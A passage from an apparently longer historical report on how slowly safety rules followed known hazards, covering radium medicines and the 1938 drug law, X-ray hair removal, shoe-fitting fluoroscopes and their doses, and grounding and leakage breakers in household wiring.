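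### Why the Food and Drug Administration could not act

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforced the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which required truthful labels. FDA's *80 Years of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) explains that Radithor was legal because its label accurately called it radioactive water. Selling a bottle without radium under the same label would have been illegal.

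False medical claims were hard to challenge too. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not prohibit them, according to the FDA's list of anniversaries. Congress banned them from labels in 1912 (Agres, *100 Years*), but the government still had to prove that the seller intended to defraud. It lost a case against Banbar, a diabetes remedy, even though it showed the court that Banbar did not work. Sellers could also move a claim from the label to an advertisement, where the agency had no authority.

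In 1933 FDA officials included Radithor in a travelling exhibition of about 100 products they could not remove from sale. A reporter called the exhibition the "American Chamber of Horrors". A bill to replace the 1906 Act spent five years in Congress. *Part II* of the FDA's history of the agency credits its passage to a disaster in 1937, when a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938.

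The new Act made it illegal to sell drugs that inherently endangered health, so an accurate label would no longer have protected Radithor. It also required makers of new drugs to prove them safe before sale, and the government no longer had to prove intent to defraud. A separate law gave the Federal Trade Commission authority over drug advertising. For radium medicines, 1938 is the best date for the first binding rule against danger rather than deception, 14 years after Blum's report and 13 years after Radithor first went on sale.

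### X-rays for unwanted hair

Dermatologists were using X-rays to remove hair in the 1890s. Lambert records that beauty shops offered the treatment in the 1930s and 1940s, by which time radiologists had long had written safety rules. X-rays remove hair by damaging the dividing cells at its root, but the beam also hits dividing cells in the skin, so operators could not treat the hair without exposing the skin. Customers who came back when the hair regrew received another dose in the same place. The international limit of 1934 applied only to workers.

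Injuries among salon customers are poorly documented. Doctors also used X-rays to remove ringworm-infected hair from children's scalps, and many of those children later developed cancer. This is only a partial comparison and cannot establish the risk to a woman who had her chin treated, because the X-rays were aimed at a different part of the body and children are more sensitive to radiation than adults.

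Lambert blames the lack of radiation laws for X-ray hair removal and names nobody who stopped it. The 1906 Act covered neither devices nor cosmetics, so it also didn't apply to Koremlu, a hair-removal cream made with thallium, a common rat poison. Its makers sold more than 120,000 jars within a year of its launch in 1930, and one woman reportedly lost her teeth, her eyesight and the ability to walk. The FDA had authority over devices and cosmetics from 1938, but beauty shops were still using X-rays in the 1940s. The trade seems to have faded out without any single order ending it.

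### Radium and the atomic energy laws

The 1938 Act covered radium in drugs, cosmetics and medical devices, but not in clocks or watches. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission to control nuclear materials, based on the needs of the weapons programme. The commission regulated uranium but had no authority over radium, which had already killed people, because radium had no role in atomic energy.

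This caused trouble at Canonsburg, Pennsylvania, where Standard Chemical had extracted radium and a later company had processed uranium. In 1965 the commission approved the burial of mixed waste on the site, and its officials argued that they had jurisdiction only over the uranium. In the 1970s, when the site was an industrial park with about 200 workers, inspectors found raised levels of radon, which comes from radium, in its buildings.

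Standard Chemical's old refinery in Pittsburgh had no federal regulator, and people forgot what the building had been used for. In 1957 a professor's wife, phoning people who shared her surname, reached the widow of a radium chemist who had been poisoned after working there. The professor asked a colleague to take a radiation detector to the refinery, and it detected radiation from outside the building. Pennsylvania's health department ordered the fifth floor evacuated. The state released the building for public use in 2003, after the bank that owned it paid for the clean-up.

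In 1978 Congress passed a law covering radium in the waste from uranium mills. It did not give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission general authority over radium-226 sources, including those in old consumer goods, until the Energy Policy Act of 2005. That was 92 years after von Sochocky's first radium watches and 59 years after the first atomic energy law. Until then, the states were mostly responsible for any general control of radium.

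### Did Byers's death move regulators faster?

Byers often gets credit for the control of radium, but the dates give little support to the idea that the death of one rich man led to controls when the deaths of factory workers had not. In *The Great Radium Scandal*, Macklis (1993) presents the scandal as having helped to bring in modern regulation of radioactive materials.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
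| 1924 | Blum reports a dial painter's diseased jaw |
| December 1928 | The Public Health Service holds its conference on radium work |
| February 1930 | The Federal Trade Commission files its complaint against Bailey |
| Autumn 1930 | Byers's jaw pains begin |
| September 1931 | Winn interviews Byers; Bailey stops contesting the case |
| December 1931 | The commission issues its order |
| March 1932 | Byers dies |
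| September 1933 | The Public Health Service publishes its advice for dial-painting plants |
| June 1938 | The new drug law takes the place of the 1906 Act |
| May 1941 | The National Bureau of Standards publishes the radium limit |

The complaint came about eight months before the pains that TIME describes, and the order came three months before Byers died. Bailey gave up in the same month as the interview, so Byers's illness may have hastened the end of the case. If so, it probably saved some months of hearings about a product that was already off the market. The dial painters' illness also helped Steiner recognise Byers's.

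The commission took 22 months to go from complaint to a binding order protecting customers, while the Public Health Service took nearly five years to go from its conference to recommendations for protecting factory workers. The commission could apply an existing law against false advertising to Bailey, but the Public Health Service could only recommend changes to employers.

Lambert thinks Byers's death did quite a lot to encourage tighter control of radium, and the medical association's withdrawal is dated to the same year. His death had much less effect in Congress, which passed the new drug law six years later because of a different disaster, a poisoned medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937. Radium, by contrast, killed its customers slowly and one at a time, and Byers's own physiotherapist denied that it had killed him.

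## X-ray machines in shoe shops, 1920 to 1981

Shoe shops also exposed their customers to X-rays. The evidence is much better than for hair removal because American health inspectors and university researchers measured the machines in the late 1940s, after shops had been using them for more than 25 years. When the first machine went on sale in 1920, doctors had been reporting X-ray burns for 24 years. Radiologists had safety rules and a numerical exposure limit for themselves well before use of the machines peaked.

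### Standing on the tube

The shoe-fitting fluoroscope was a wooden cabinet about 1.2 metres tall, with an opening near the floor for the customer's feet. ORAU's *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)* describes how it worked. The X-ray tube sat directly under the feet, with a one-millimetre aluminium filter between them. The rays passed up through the feet and shoes to a fluorescent screen, which showed the bones and the outline of the shoe. Three viewing ports on top let the child, a parent and the sales assistant look at the same time. Most machines had a push-button timer that ran from 5 to 45 seconds, and the most common setting was 20. Some also had three strength settings, the highest for men and the lowest for children.

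The aluminium gave the customer little protection. It absorbed some of the weakest rays, but the rest had to pass through to form the picture.

Jacob Lowe, a Boston doctor, has the best claim to inventing the shoe-fitting fluoroscope. During the First World War he built a fluoroscope to examine soldiers' injured feet without removing their boots. He adapted it for shoe shops, showed it at a retailers' convention in Boston in 1920 and sold it as the Foot-O-Scope for $900. Shops were advertising it in the New York Times by September. Lowe later assigned his patent to the Adrian Company of Milwaukee, and the Pedoscope Company sold a similar machine in Britain.

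Clarence Karrer, whose father dealt in X-ray equipment in Milwaukee, claimed he built such machines in about 1924. He said he stopped because the Radiological Society of North America complained that the machines "lowered the dignity of the profession of radiology". The story comes from a 1978 letter about a chance meeting with Karrer, so it is weak evidence. If it is true, radiologists objected to the shoe machines within a few years of their launch, but their concern was the profession's dignity.

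The machine was meant to sell shoes. O. C. Hartridge, founder of the Pedoscope Company, said in 1937 that it impressed customers with the shop's reliability, and that if a customer insisted on the wrong shoes anyway, "it puts the onus on them" (quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Here's Looking at You, Kids*). *Baring the Sole* (Duffin and Hayter, 2000), the standard account, called the machine "an elaborate form of advertising" (quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Better Feet Through Radiation*). Shoe salesmen in at least one survey also thought it was a gimmick.

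In the early 1950s, about 10,000 machines were in use in the United States, 3,000 in Britain and 1,000 in Canada. Some small towns had several. The Road Home's *Forty years of x-ray vision in Port Angeles, WA* (2018) counts four in a town of about 11,200 people. The share of shoe shops with one is unknown, but ORAU calls the machine a common fixture from the 1930s onwards, so the 1930s is a reasonable date for mass adoption.

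### Why the limits stopped at the shop door

The international limit of 1934 covered only people who worked with X-rays. Nobody had set a limit for children trying on shoes, because they were neither workers nor patients in a doctor's care. The limit would have made sense for sales assistants, but no inspector was responsible for applying it in shoe shops.

Wisconsin 101's *The Rise and Fall of Shoe Fitting Fluoroscopes*, a university history, finds no exposure data from before the late 1940s to show whether the shops had a problem, although X-ray deaths and the first exposure guidelines were known before the machines spread. Shoe assistants, unlike radiologists, had no professional society to write safety rules for them, and a customer who developed a skin problem years later had little reason to connect it to a shoe shop.

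No federal agency regulated the machines. The Food and Drug Administration never acted against them because it had no authority over devices that emit radiation until 1971, according to its historian, Vanessa Burrows, in AuntMinnie's *FDA reviews history of 'shoe-fitting fluoroscope'* (2017). Some other accounts say that the agency banned the machines in 1953. The manufacturers also kept the machines somewhat separate from medical use. Adrian's installation instructions, for example, told shops to send anyone who wanted a bone examined to a doctor or an X-ray laboratory.

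Fluoroscopes outside hospitals had caused serious injuries by then. According to The Henry Ford, an American history museum, a fluoroscope in the California Shipbuilding Corporation's first-aid station caused mutilating radiation injuries to 57 workers between 1941 and 1943.

### Two roentgens in five seconds

The first numerical limit for shoe machines came in 1946, 26 years after Lowe's convention. The American Standards Association, which published voluntary industrial standards, set a limit of 2 roentgens to the feet for each five-second exposure and 12 exposures a year for a child, which allowed a child up to 24 roentgens a year. One exposure at the limit gave the feet 20 times the 0.1 roentgens that American experts then allowed a radiation worker's body in a day. A higher limit was defensible for feet, which tolerate radiation much better than the blood-forming organs do, but radiation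 workers, unlike shoe customers, were exposed because their jobs required it.

The standard assumed a five-second viewing, but the most common timer setting was 20 seconds. A machine that met the standard by giving 2 roentgens in five seconds gave 8 in 20 seconds, four times the intended exposure. Three 20-second viewings used up a child's allowance for the year.

### What the surveys measured

In 1948 W. G. Fredrick and R. G. Smith reported that machines in Detroit produced 16 to 75 roentgens a minute at the place where customers put their feet. The number of machines surveyed is uncertain. Braceworks' *When x-rays were all the rage* (2022), which reprints an article by the historian Allison Marsh, gives 43, while The Road Home gives 23.

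Charles Williams of the Harvard School of Public Health published measurements of 12 machines the following year. The strongest machine he measured was more than four times as powerful as the strongest in Detroit. The health physicist Dade Moeller provided a third set of figures in 1996, when he reviewed measurements from the late 1940s. The table converts all three sets to the same unit, roentgens to the feet.

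| Measurements | Per minute | In a 5-second viewing | In a 20-second viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit, 1948 | 16–75 | 1.3–6.3 | 5–25 |
| Williams, 1949 | 30–348 | 2.5–29 | 10–116 |
| Moeller's review | 21–42 | 1.8–3.5 | 7–14 |

Moeller reported that more than 60% of the machines inspected exceeded the 1946 limit, which fits the third row, where most of the five-second range is above 2 roentgens. Time magazine reported Williams's results as 5 to 58 times the maximum safe dose. It was comparing the doses from a 20-second viewing, 10 to 116 roentgens, with the same 2-roentgen limit.

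One 20-second viewing at the strongest machine in Detroit gave a child slightly more than the allowance for a year. Burns were still unlikely after one visit, because reddening the skin took roughly 600 roentgens, or 24 viewings at that machine. At Williams's strongest machine it would have taken only about five viewings, so a child trying on several pairs of shoes might have come close in an afternoon.

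A reasonable estimate for a typical American shop is 5 to 25 roentgens per viewing. One review of the subject gives an exposure of only 1 roentgen a minute, which none of these surveys supports. ESR's *Shoe Salesmen + X-rays = 'Pedoscope'*, a blog post from the European Society of Radiology, puts the published measurements at 12 to 107 roentgens a minute. It also gives the upper figure as about 1 gray, a modern unit equal to roughly 100 roentgens, so the low figure may come from someone writing roentgens instead of grays. The low figure could also refer to British machines, which produced about a tenth as much radiation as American ones, according to measurements published in 1956. But the American average was about 13 roentgens in 20 seconds, or 39 a minute, so the British machines would still have produced about 4 a minute.

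### Stray radiation and hands in the beam

X-rays also leaked and scattered out of the cabinet. Moeller gives the dose to a customer's pelvis as 30 to 170 millirem (0.3 to 1.7 millisieverts) in 20 seconds. At the top of that range, twelve viewings a year would give a child's pelvis about 20 millisieverts. Today's annual limit for radiation workers is also 20 millisieverts, though it applies to the whole body.

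Williams found more than 100 milliroentgens an hour three metres in front of one machine. According to The Road Home's summary of the Harvard work, a person who spent an hour in the shop's waiting chairs could receive a worker's permissible daily dose. But the rate applies only while the tube is on, so an hour of exposure would take 180 viewings of 20 seconds each. Few shops can have fitted that many customers in a day.

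The same calculation is fairly reassuring about an assistant who stood near the machine. H. Bavley, writing in *National Safety News* in 1950, reported an average of 114 milliroentgens an hour at five feet (1.5 metres) in front:

- Twenty viewings of 20 seconds each come to 400 seconds, or about 0.11 hours.
- At 114 milliroentgens an hour, the assistant receives about 13 milliroentgens a day.
- Over a six-day week that is 76 milliroentgens, a quarter of the 300 that American experts had settled on in 1948.

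Monitoring of American sales staff showed similar or lower exposures at the pelvis, averaging 7 milliroentgens a week with a maximum of 95. An assistant in a very busy shop or beside a badly leaking cabinet could have exceeded the limit, but most assistants probably did not.

The main danger to staff was the direct beam. Many assistants put a hand into the opening to squeeze the shoe while they watched the screen. In 1949 experts recommended a limit for hands equivalent to about 1.5 roentgens a week. At about 45 roentgens a minute, the middle of the Detroit range, a hand in the beam would reach that limit in two seconds. The shoe and foot would have absorbed some of the radiation first, but an assistant who did this with every customer would have exceeded the limit many times over.

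### The few documented injuries

The known cases fit this pattern. In the worst, which Bavley described in 1950, a shoe model was burned so badly by radiation that surgeons amputated her leg. In 1957 H. Kopp, of the Finsen Institute in Copenhagen, described a 56-year-old woman with severe pain and what looked like radiation burns in her right leg and foot. According to Amusing Planet's *The Shoe Fitting Machines That Blasted You With Radiation* (2019), she had worked in a shoe shop for ten years and used the machine 15 to 20 times a day. She sometimes put her own foot in it to show frightened children that it did not hurt. ORAU mentions a saleswoman with almost the same working history and dermatitis of the hands, who may be the same person.

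ORAU also reports no injuries among customers, which was a fair summary of the early record, but a later case may be an exception. *Squamous Cell Carcinoma (SCC) and Chronic Radiation Dermatitis* (Yue, Lombardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 78-year-old woman with skin cancers and long-term radiation damage on both feet. At 13 and 14 she had visited a friend's family shoe shop almost daily and played with the machine. The damage stopped sharply at the ankle, and she reported no skin cancers elsewhere, which suggests the machine was a cause. But she also had sun-sensitive skin, and X-rays are less strongly linked to this type of cancer than to some others. The paper gives a latency of more than 50 years, but her skin problems had begun 25 years earlier, so about 40 years is closer.

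An ordinary customer had perhaps a few viewings a year, and any resulting cancer would be almost impossible to trace to the machine. Researchers used company payrolls to find the radium dial painters decades later, and could measure the radium still in their bones. But shoe shops kept no list of the children who used the machine, and X-rays leave nothing in the body to measure. A study would also have needed the output of each machine, the number of viewings and a comparison group who had never used one, which would have been hard to find when most children bought shoes from the same kinds of shop. The lack of proven harm to customers is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

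### How the trade answered

Manufacturers used the voluntary standard as a selling point. In an advertisement from the late 1940s, Adrian promised a machine built in full compliance with the American Standards Association's requirements, told parents that correctly fitted shoes protected their children's feet, and mentioned a seal of commendation from *Parents' Magazine*. Shoe retailers in Australia told newspapers that the machines were harmless and resented attempts to ban them.

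The Pedoscope Company made similar promises in Britain. A 1956 machine in the Thackray Museum in Leeds has a gold label guaranteeing that it meets safety requirements and is safe in normal use. The Science Museum Group's *Pedoscope X-ray apparatus* describes another with a health warning that suggests a maximum of 12 fittings but leaves customers to keep count. Twelve was also the American limit for a child, so the figure probably came from the 1946 standard.

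### From New York's limit to Pennsylvania's ban

New York State adopted requirements like those of the 1946 standard in 1948. This seems to have been the first binding rule on the machines, 28 years after they went on sale. Other states and large cities followed. The rule in Milwaukee, the centre of the American trade, dates from 24 November 1950, according to the Wisconsin Historical Society. Manufacturers worried about having to build a different machine for each place, much as the electric lighting companies had in the 1890s. They asked the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, an association of workplace-health officials, for a uniform standard. It published one in 1950, and the manufacturers could then advertise that they met it.

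Doctors wanted the machines removed, and by the early 1950s the American College of Surgeons, the American College of Radiology and the New York Academy of Medicine had all issued warnings. Most doctors could only warn, but the District of Columbia's Commission on Medical Licensure found a way to restrict the machines despite the lack of a law. Time's *Medicine* reports that the commission allowed only licensed operators to use them, and no shop assistant could qualify for a licence. The commission estimated that a child might receive 10 roentgens in ten seconds, which is within the Detroit range. A doctor called this "ten too many for a useless exposure". Massachusetts later required a licensed physician to operate the machine, which had much the same effect.

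Pennsylvania passed the first outright state ban in 1957, 37 years after the first sale and 11 after the first numerical limit. Burrows reports that by 1970, 33 states had banned the machines and the other 17 had restricted them. The Wisconsin Historical Society gives 34 states by 1960, so at least one of the two counts must be wrong. Lawrence (2008), in a medical trade magazine, agrees with the FDA's figure.

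### Britain's agreement with the shoe trade

Duffin and Hayter searched for British and Canadian legislation on the machines and found none. Britain acted by negotiation instead. In June 1956, the Medical Research Council recommended using the machines only for orthopaedic reasons, and an MP, Dr Stross, asked the government to legislate (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1956). The government sent the question to a panel of experts. In February 1958, another MP pointed out that Sweden and several American states had already banned the machines. The minister replied that a Danish injury, probably that of Kopp's patient, seemed to have come from a faulty machine of a type not used in Britain (Hansard, 1958).

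Manufacturers and shops then agreed to follow Home Office safety requirements from 1 July 1958, with five years to modify existing machines. When Dr Stross's colleague Mr Skeffington asked whether five years was too long, the Home Secretary, R. A. Butler, answered that even unmodified machines were unlikely to harm any individual. He said the main purpose was to minimise what the machines added to natural radiation (Hansard, 1959). By then experts thought that any exposure might carry some risk, so a small dose to millions of people could matter even if the risk to each customer was low. Since the machines were a sales gimmick, this was a stronger argument for removing them than for taking five years to improve them.

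### Bans or falling demand?

American shops were giving up the machines before most of the bans. ORAU's *What is a shoe-fitting fluoroscope?* says American manufacture had ended by the mid-1950s, by the time of Pennsylvania's ban. The machines had nearly vanished from American shops by 1960, and ORAU lists pressure from insurance companies as one cause, along with the warnings and the new rules. A shop in Port Angeles stopped using its two machines in 1961. The Wisconsin Historical Society thinks the loss of marketing value did more than regulation to end their use. This is plausible, because shops used the machines mainly to reassure parents, and they no longer served that purpose once parents were afraid of them.

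A safety limit and early regulation also helped reduce demand. The surveys of 1948 and 1949 gave doctors and journalists numbers to quote, and inspectors were measuring the machines partly because they now had a limit to compare them with. Early state and city rules also made it a bad time for shops to spend several hundred dollars on a new machine. Britain and Canada, which had no bans, offer a rough comparison. Some shops there used the machines until at least 1970, while nearly all were gone from the United States by the mid-1960s. The bans and the insurers probably shortened the last stage by several years, after bad publicity had caused most of the decline.

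In 1981 a shop in Madison, West Virginia, was still using a shoe-fitting X-ray machine in breach of state law. The FDA later lent the machine to the Museum of Quackery.

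## Protection against electric shock in homes already wired, 1889 to the present

House wiring stays in the walls for decades, so rules for new wiring reach existing homes slowly, if at all. The earliest rules dealt almost entirely with fire. The New York insurers wrote theirs in 1881 to protect buildings, and according to the IET, only three of the British rules of 1882 came under the heading "Danger to Person". Electric shock first became a public issue because of deaths in the street.

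### The New York wires

By the late 1880s, telegraph, telephone, burglar-alarm and lighting wires hung in a tangle above New York's streets, and some of the lighting wires carried thousands of volts. According to the City University of New York, wires often snapped in wind or under ice. From 1884 the city passed ordinances to bury them, but businessmen such as Jay Gould, the head of Western Union, won injunctions against enforcement.

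On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, was working on what should have been low-voltage telegraph wires when he grabbed one that had touched a high-voltage lighting line many blocks away. The current killed him almost at once in front of a lunchtime crowd of thousands, and his body hung burning in the wires for most of an hour. *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004) recounts that Mayor Hugh Grant ordered the high-voltage alternating-current arc lights off, and the main streets went dark three days after the death. The companies won another injunction, but a court lifted it in December. The city, which had wanted the wires underground for five years, cut them down about two months after Feeks died.

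Thomas Edison also saw an opportunity in Feeks's death. His companies sold low-voltage direct current, while his rivals, chiefly George Westinghouse, sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Edison's company had already paid for part of a campaign against alternating current, including public experiments that killed dogs. Joseph Ignatius Constantine Clarke, a New York newspaperman who saw Feeks die, wrote to Edison that day to say the death would make Edison's views "most opportune".

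Edison published his views in November. He opposed burying the wires because he thought that no insulation would hold high voltage for long and that underground faults would carry it into houses and shops. He wanted to cap direct current at 600 or 700 volts and would have preferred to prohibit alternating current altogether. He wrote that his rivals used high voltage only to save on copper and land. By his figures, forty arc lamps on four 500-volt circuits took two and a half times as much copper as the same lamps on one 2,000-volt circuit.

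Edison was right that alternating current can stop a hand from letting go of a wire, and people do withstand direct current better. But he also called direct current harmless and said that 220 volts would send a barely detectable current through the body. That is roughly true when the skin is dry, but through wet skin the same voltage can drive 220 milliamps, which is dangerous. Westinghouse replied that streetcars and gas lighting had killed 87 people in a year, compared with five killed by electric shock, and that alternating current had killed nobody at home.

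Alternating current won out over direct current within a few years, partly because transformers could lower the voltage before it entered a house. Homes ended up with about 120 volts in the United States and 240 in Britain, and both voltages can kill.

### How a faulty appliance electrocutes someone

Suppose a wire comes loose inside a washing machine and touches its metal case. The machine may go on working normally:

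1. The case is now at the full voltage of the supply, but little or no current flows from it, because the machine stands on rubber feet and has no path to earth.
2. Someone with wet hands touches the case and a metal water tap at the same time.
3. The tap is connected to earth, and so is the electricity supply, usually where it enters the house. The person completes the circuit, and current flows through one arm, the chest and the other arm.
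4. The fuse stays intact, because the current through a human body is a tiny fraction of what the fuse allows.

Grounding (earthing in Britain) connects an appliance's metal case to earth through a wire. As soon as a loose live wire touches the case, a large current flows through the ground wire. If the whole loop has a resistance of half an ohm, 120 volts drive 240 amps through it. That quickly blows a 15-amp fuse and cuts off power to the washing machine, ideally before anyone touches it.

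Grounding depends on an unbroken wire, and a broken one gives no sign until a fault occurs. The National Bureau of Standards' *Survey of Ground Fault Circuit Interrupter Usage* (1976) cites an Underwriters Laboratories finding that only 13% of American power tools were properly grounded, and a survey of hospitals that found a broken ground wire in 30 of 45 adapter plugs. A ground wire can also cause electrocution if it is connected to the wrong terminal, which can make the appliance's case live. Somebody repairing a plug had made this mistake in 21 of 88 electrocutions investigated in Australia.

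### When the codes required grounding

The usual date for the first British earthing requirement is 1934, in the tenth edition of the wiring rules. That date comes from DIYWiki's *Wiring regs history*, a hobbyists' page that cites no source, and the IET's short history does not mention it. If the date is right, the requirement came around the time half of British homes had electricity. DIYWiki dates the requirement for earthed lighting circuits to 1966.

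The American dates are firmer because electricians have quoted the code's wording. The trade forum thread *when were ground wires 1st required* traces the grounding rule to 1947, when the National Electrical Code required a grounded socket in the laundry. The 1956 edition added places such as open porches and garages, where people stand on the ground. In *Question over old outlets*, an electrician named Hildenbrand quotes the 1962 text, which extended the rule to all sockets on 15-amp and 20-amp circuits. Mass adoption came in about 1925, so this general rule took about 37 years to follow.

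*Sometimes It Pays To Complain* (Ode, 2020) credits householders' complaints with the 1962 rule that extended grounding to every room. New homes of the period had laundry rooms, where rubber hoses insulated the washing machine from the copper water pipes. People kept the water turned off while the machine was idle, and got a shock when they reached across it to turn the water back on. Manufacturers began supplying a metal strap to join the machine to the pipe, but then a motor fault could make the pipe live. Complaints may well explain the 1962 rule, but they cannot explain the laundry rule, which was already 15 years old.

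### A breaker that measures the leak

A leakage breaker is a switch that cuts the power when current escapes from the circuit. Americans call it a ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI) and the British a residual current device (RCD). Both of the circuit's wires pass through a small transformer. Normally the current going out equals the current coming back, and their magnetic effects cancel. If some of the current returns through a person and the earth instead, the difference between the two currents produces a voltage in a third winding, which triggers the switch.

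Since the 1920s, engineers had protected high-voltage lines with breakers that tripped when current leaked, but a breaker for a 200-amp line tripped only at a leak of 20 to 40 amps. Later German industrial breakers tripped at about half an amp. In about 1960, French and Austrian engineers lowered the threshold to 25 to 30 milliamps. Charles Dalziel, an electrical engineer at the University of California, built a transistorised American version that tripped at five milliamps. The National Bureau of Standards dates it to 1962, and *A Look at Electrical History* (Newton, 1996) dates it to 1961.

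Dalziel knew what the breaker had to do because he had measured how electric current affects people. He began his experiments in 1941, according to Newton. Each of 28 healthy volunteers held a copper wire in one hand and put the other on a brass plate. Dalziel raised the current and repeatedly asked them to drop the wire, until they couldn't. This happened at an average of 16 milliamps for men and 11 for women. Nearly all men could still let go at 9 milliamps, and nearly all women at 6. He never got reliable figures for children. He used dogs, pigs, calves and sheep to find the current that disrupts the heart.

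The table compares these currents in a British kitchen where a kettle has a live metal body and a broken earth wire. Someone with wet hands touches the kettle and the tap at the same time. If their body has a resistance of 1,000 ohms, the 230-volt supply sends 230 milliamps through it.

| Event | Current in milliamps |
|---|---|
| American leakage breaker trips | 5 |
| Average man cannot let go | 16 |
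| Breathing muscles may be paralysed | 20 |
| British leakage breaker trips | 30 |
| Heart may go into fibrillation | 100 |
| Current through the person at the kettle | 230 |
| Rating of the fuse in the kettle's plug | 13,000 |

The person is receiving more than twice the current that can stop a heart, and the fuse would let through 56 times what the person is receiving. The breaker trips at less than a third of the current that can stop a heart.

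A British breaker may not protect someone with drier skin. At a resistance of 10,000 ohms, the current is 23 milliamps, which may not trip the breaker but could leave the person unable to let go of the kettle. The lower American setting avoids this but causes more false alarms, because ordinary wiring and appliances always leak a little current.

A breaker shortens a shock without weakening it, so its speed matters as much as its setting. Underwriters Laboratories allows the American type (20/*I*)^1.43 seconds to trip, where *I* is the leakage in milliamps. The limit is one second at 20 milliamps and 0.025 seconds at 264. Dalziel estimated that the current needed to cause fibrillation is inversely proportional to the square root of the shock's duration. By that rule, a shock of 0.025 seconds must be about six times as strong as a one-second shock to be equally dangerous. The person at the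 kettle would feel a painful jolt but almost certainly survive.

### Room by room

In *Transistorized ground-fault interrupter reduces shock hazard* (1970), Dalziel called his device by far the most radical of the four recognised protections against shock; the others were isolation, insulation and grounding. The code extended its use gradually, starting near water. The American dates below come mostly from *What Is a GFCI?*, a fact sheet from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission.

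| Year | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Near swimming pools | |
| 1973 | Outdoor sockets | |
| 1975 | Bathrooms | |
| 1978 | Garages | |
| 1981 | | Equipment used outdoors |
| 1987 | Kitchens | |
| 1990 | Crawl spaces and unfinished basements | |
| 1991 | | Sockets likely to supply outdoor equipment |
| 1993 | Sinks at home bars | |
| 2005 | Laundry and utility sinks | |
| 2008 | | Nearly all household sockets |
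| 2018 | | Household lighting circuits |

The CPSC dates the breaker requirement for underwater pool lights to 1968. The National Bureau of Standards compared the code's editions in 1976 and found that the 1968 edition only recommended breakers for sockets near pools and that the first requirements came in 1971. The Bureau's account is the better evidence. The requirement for laundry sinks came 43 years after the breaker and 58 years after the code first called for a grounded socket in the laundry.

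The rules were sometimes delayed or weakened. In July 1974 OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, postponed enforcing the requirement for breakers on building sites. The 1971 code suggested breakers for boatyards, but the 1975 edition dropped the suggestion, apparently because boats leak too much current.

The early British dates are less certain. Posts on electricians' forums quote the outdoor rules from the fifteenth edition (*RCD Protection on sockets*) and the sixteenth (*what edition was rcds introduced*). The IET's history lists the general rule for sockets under 2005, but trade guides place it in the seventeenth edition, of 2008, which is more likely. The standards body BSI confirms that the 2018 edition extended the rule to lighting circuits in homes.

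### Why old houses kept the hazard

New editions of the British wiring code usually apply only to new work and major renovation. In its summary of the 2018 changes, BSI says that older installations may not comply, but are not necessarily unsafe or in need of upgrading. The American code is not retroactive either. In 1976, only about 15% of American homes built before 1970 had grounded sockets. The National Bureau of Standards thought that older houses might be more dangerous than new ones, but found that officials were making no noticeable effort to require breakers in them.

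The delay had a technical excuse. If a house's old wiring leaks 3 milliamps and its old refrigerator another 2.5, a five-milliamp breaker trips even when nobody is touching anything. The owner will probably remove a breaker that keeps cutting off the refrigerator. Price mattered too, as a breaker socket had a list price of $40 to $50 or more in the mid-1970s.

The exemption can last as long as the house. *Replacing Receptacles in Your House*, from the City of Fairfax, Virginia, says residents may replace an old two-prong socket with a new two-prong socket without a permit. ESFI's *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters* gives 1978 as the median year of construction for American homes. About half of all homes were therefore built at least nine years before the rule for kitchens, and have kitchen breakers only if somebody chose to add them or renovated.

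Leakage breakers are fairly easy to add because they need no ground wire. They compare the current in the two wires that every circuit already has. The American code lets an electrician replace an ungrounded socket with a breaker socket if it is labeled "No Equipment Ground". A breaker protects slightly better with a ground wire, because it then trips when the fault occurs. Without one, it trips when a person touches the appliance and gets a brief shock. Ode (2013), in *Digging Into The Past*, describes an inspector who objected to such a replacement because the equipment's instructions called for a grounded socket. Ode thought the breaker was enough unless the equipment needed the ground wire to work.

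### How many deaths the rules prevented

The number of Americans electrocuted each year, per person in the population, fell by about 83% between 1971–80 and 2011–20. In the first decade an average of 1,101 people died each year, 491 of them in accidents involving consumer products, according to NEMA (2022), the electrical manufacturers' association. *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023) counts 2,749 deaths in all for 2011–20, or 275 a year.

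ESFI claims that electrocutions from consumer products fell 93% between 1975 and 2020, and credits leakage breakers. Much of that drop comes from a change in counting. Hnatov (2009), in *2004 Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products*, explains that the CPSC used to assume that any product-related electrocution at a home or farm belonged in its figures. Once its staff could read nearly all the death certificates, the estimate for 2002 dropped from 180 to 60.

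| Period | All electrocutions per year | Consumer products, old count | Consumer products, new count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–80 | 1,101 | 491 | |
| 2002 | 432 | 180 | 60 |
| 2003 | 377 | 160 | 60 |
| 2011–17 | 264 | | about 60 |
| 2018–20 | 300 | | 100 |

Deaths from consumer products fell by about two-thirds between the 1970s and 2003 on the old count and were flat from 2003 to 2017 on the new one, so two-thirds is a better figure for the fall than 93%.

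Even that is too much to credit to the rules for homes. All other electrocutions, mostly of workers and people who touched power lines, fell 64%, from 610 a year in the 1970s to 217 in 2003. Household breakers could have prevented few of those deaths. Something else was making electricity safer for everyone, and it presumably helped at home too. One example is double insulation, which lets a power tool do without a ground wire. It had a good safety record by 1976, although two or three people had died after reaching into water for a double-insulated shaver they had dropped.

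The rules must still have saved many lives. In *Easily Installed Device Protects Family Against Electrocution* (1989), the CPSC estimated that breakers could save about 200 of the roughly 300 Americans dying each year of electric shock in or around their homes. By that estimate, two-thirds of the deaths were still preventable 27 years after the breaker's invention, mostly because homes did not have one. No study separates the effect of the rules from that of better appliances and safer habits, but the rules plausibly account for a substantial minority of the fall in deaths at home and a much smaller share of the national fall.

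Electrocutions involving consumer products rose most recently to about 100 a year in 2018–20, but the rise has little to do with wiring codes. A third of the reports mentioned fractal wood burning, a craft that uses high voltage to burn branching patterns into wood. Hobbyists often power it with the transformer from a microwave oven. A leakage breaker on the house circuit would probably not trip, because the current through the victim returns to the transformer and the currents in the house wires stay equal.

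## The delays compared, and what set off each standard
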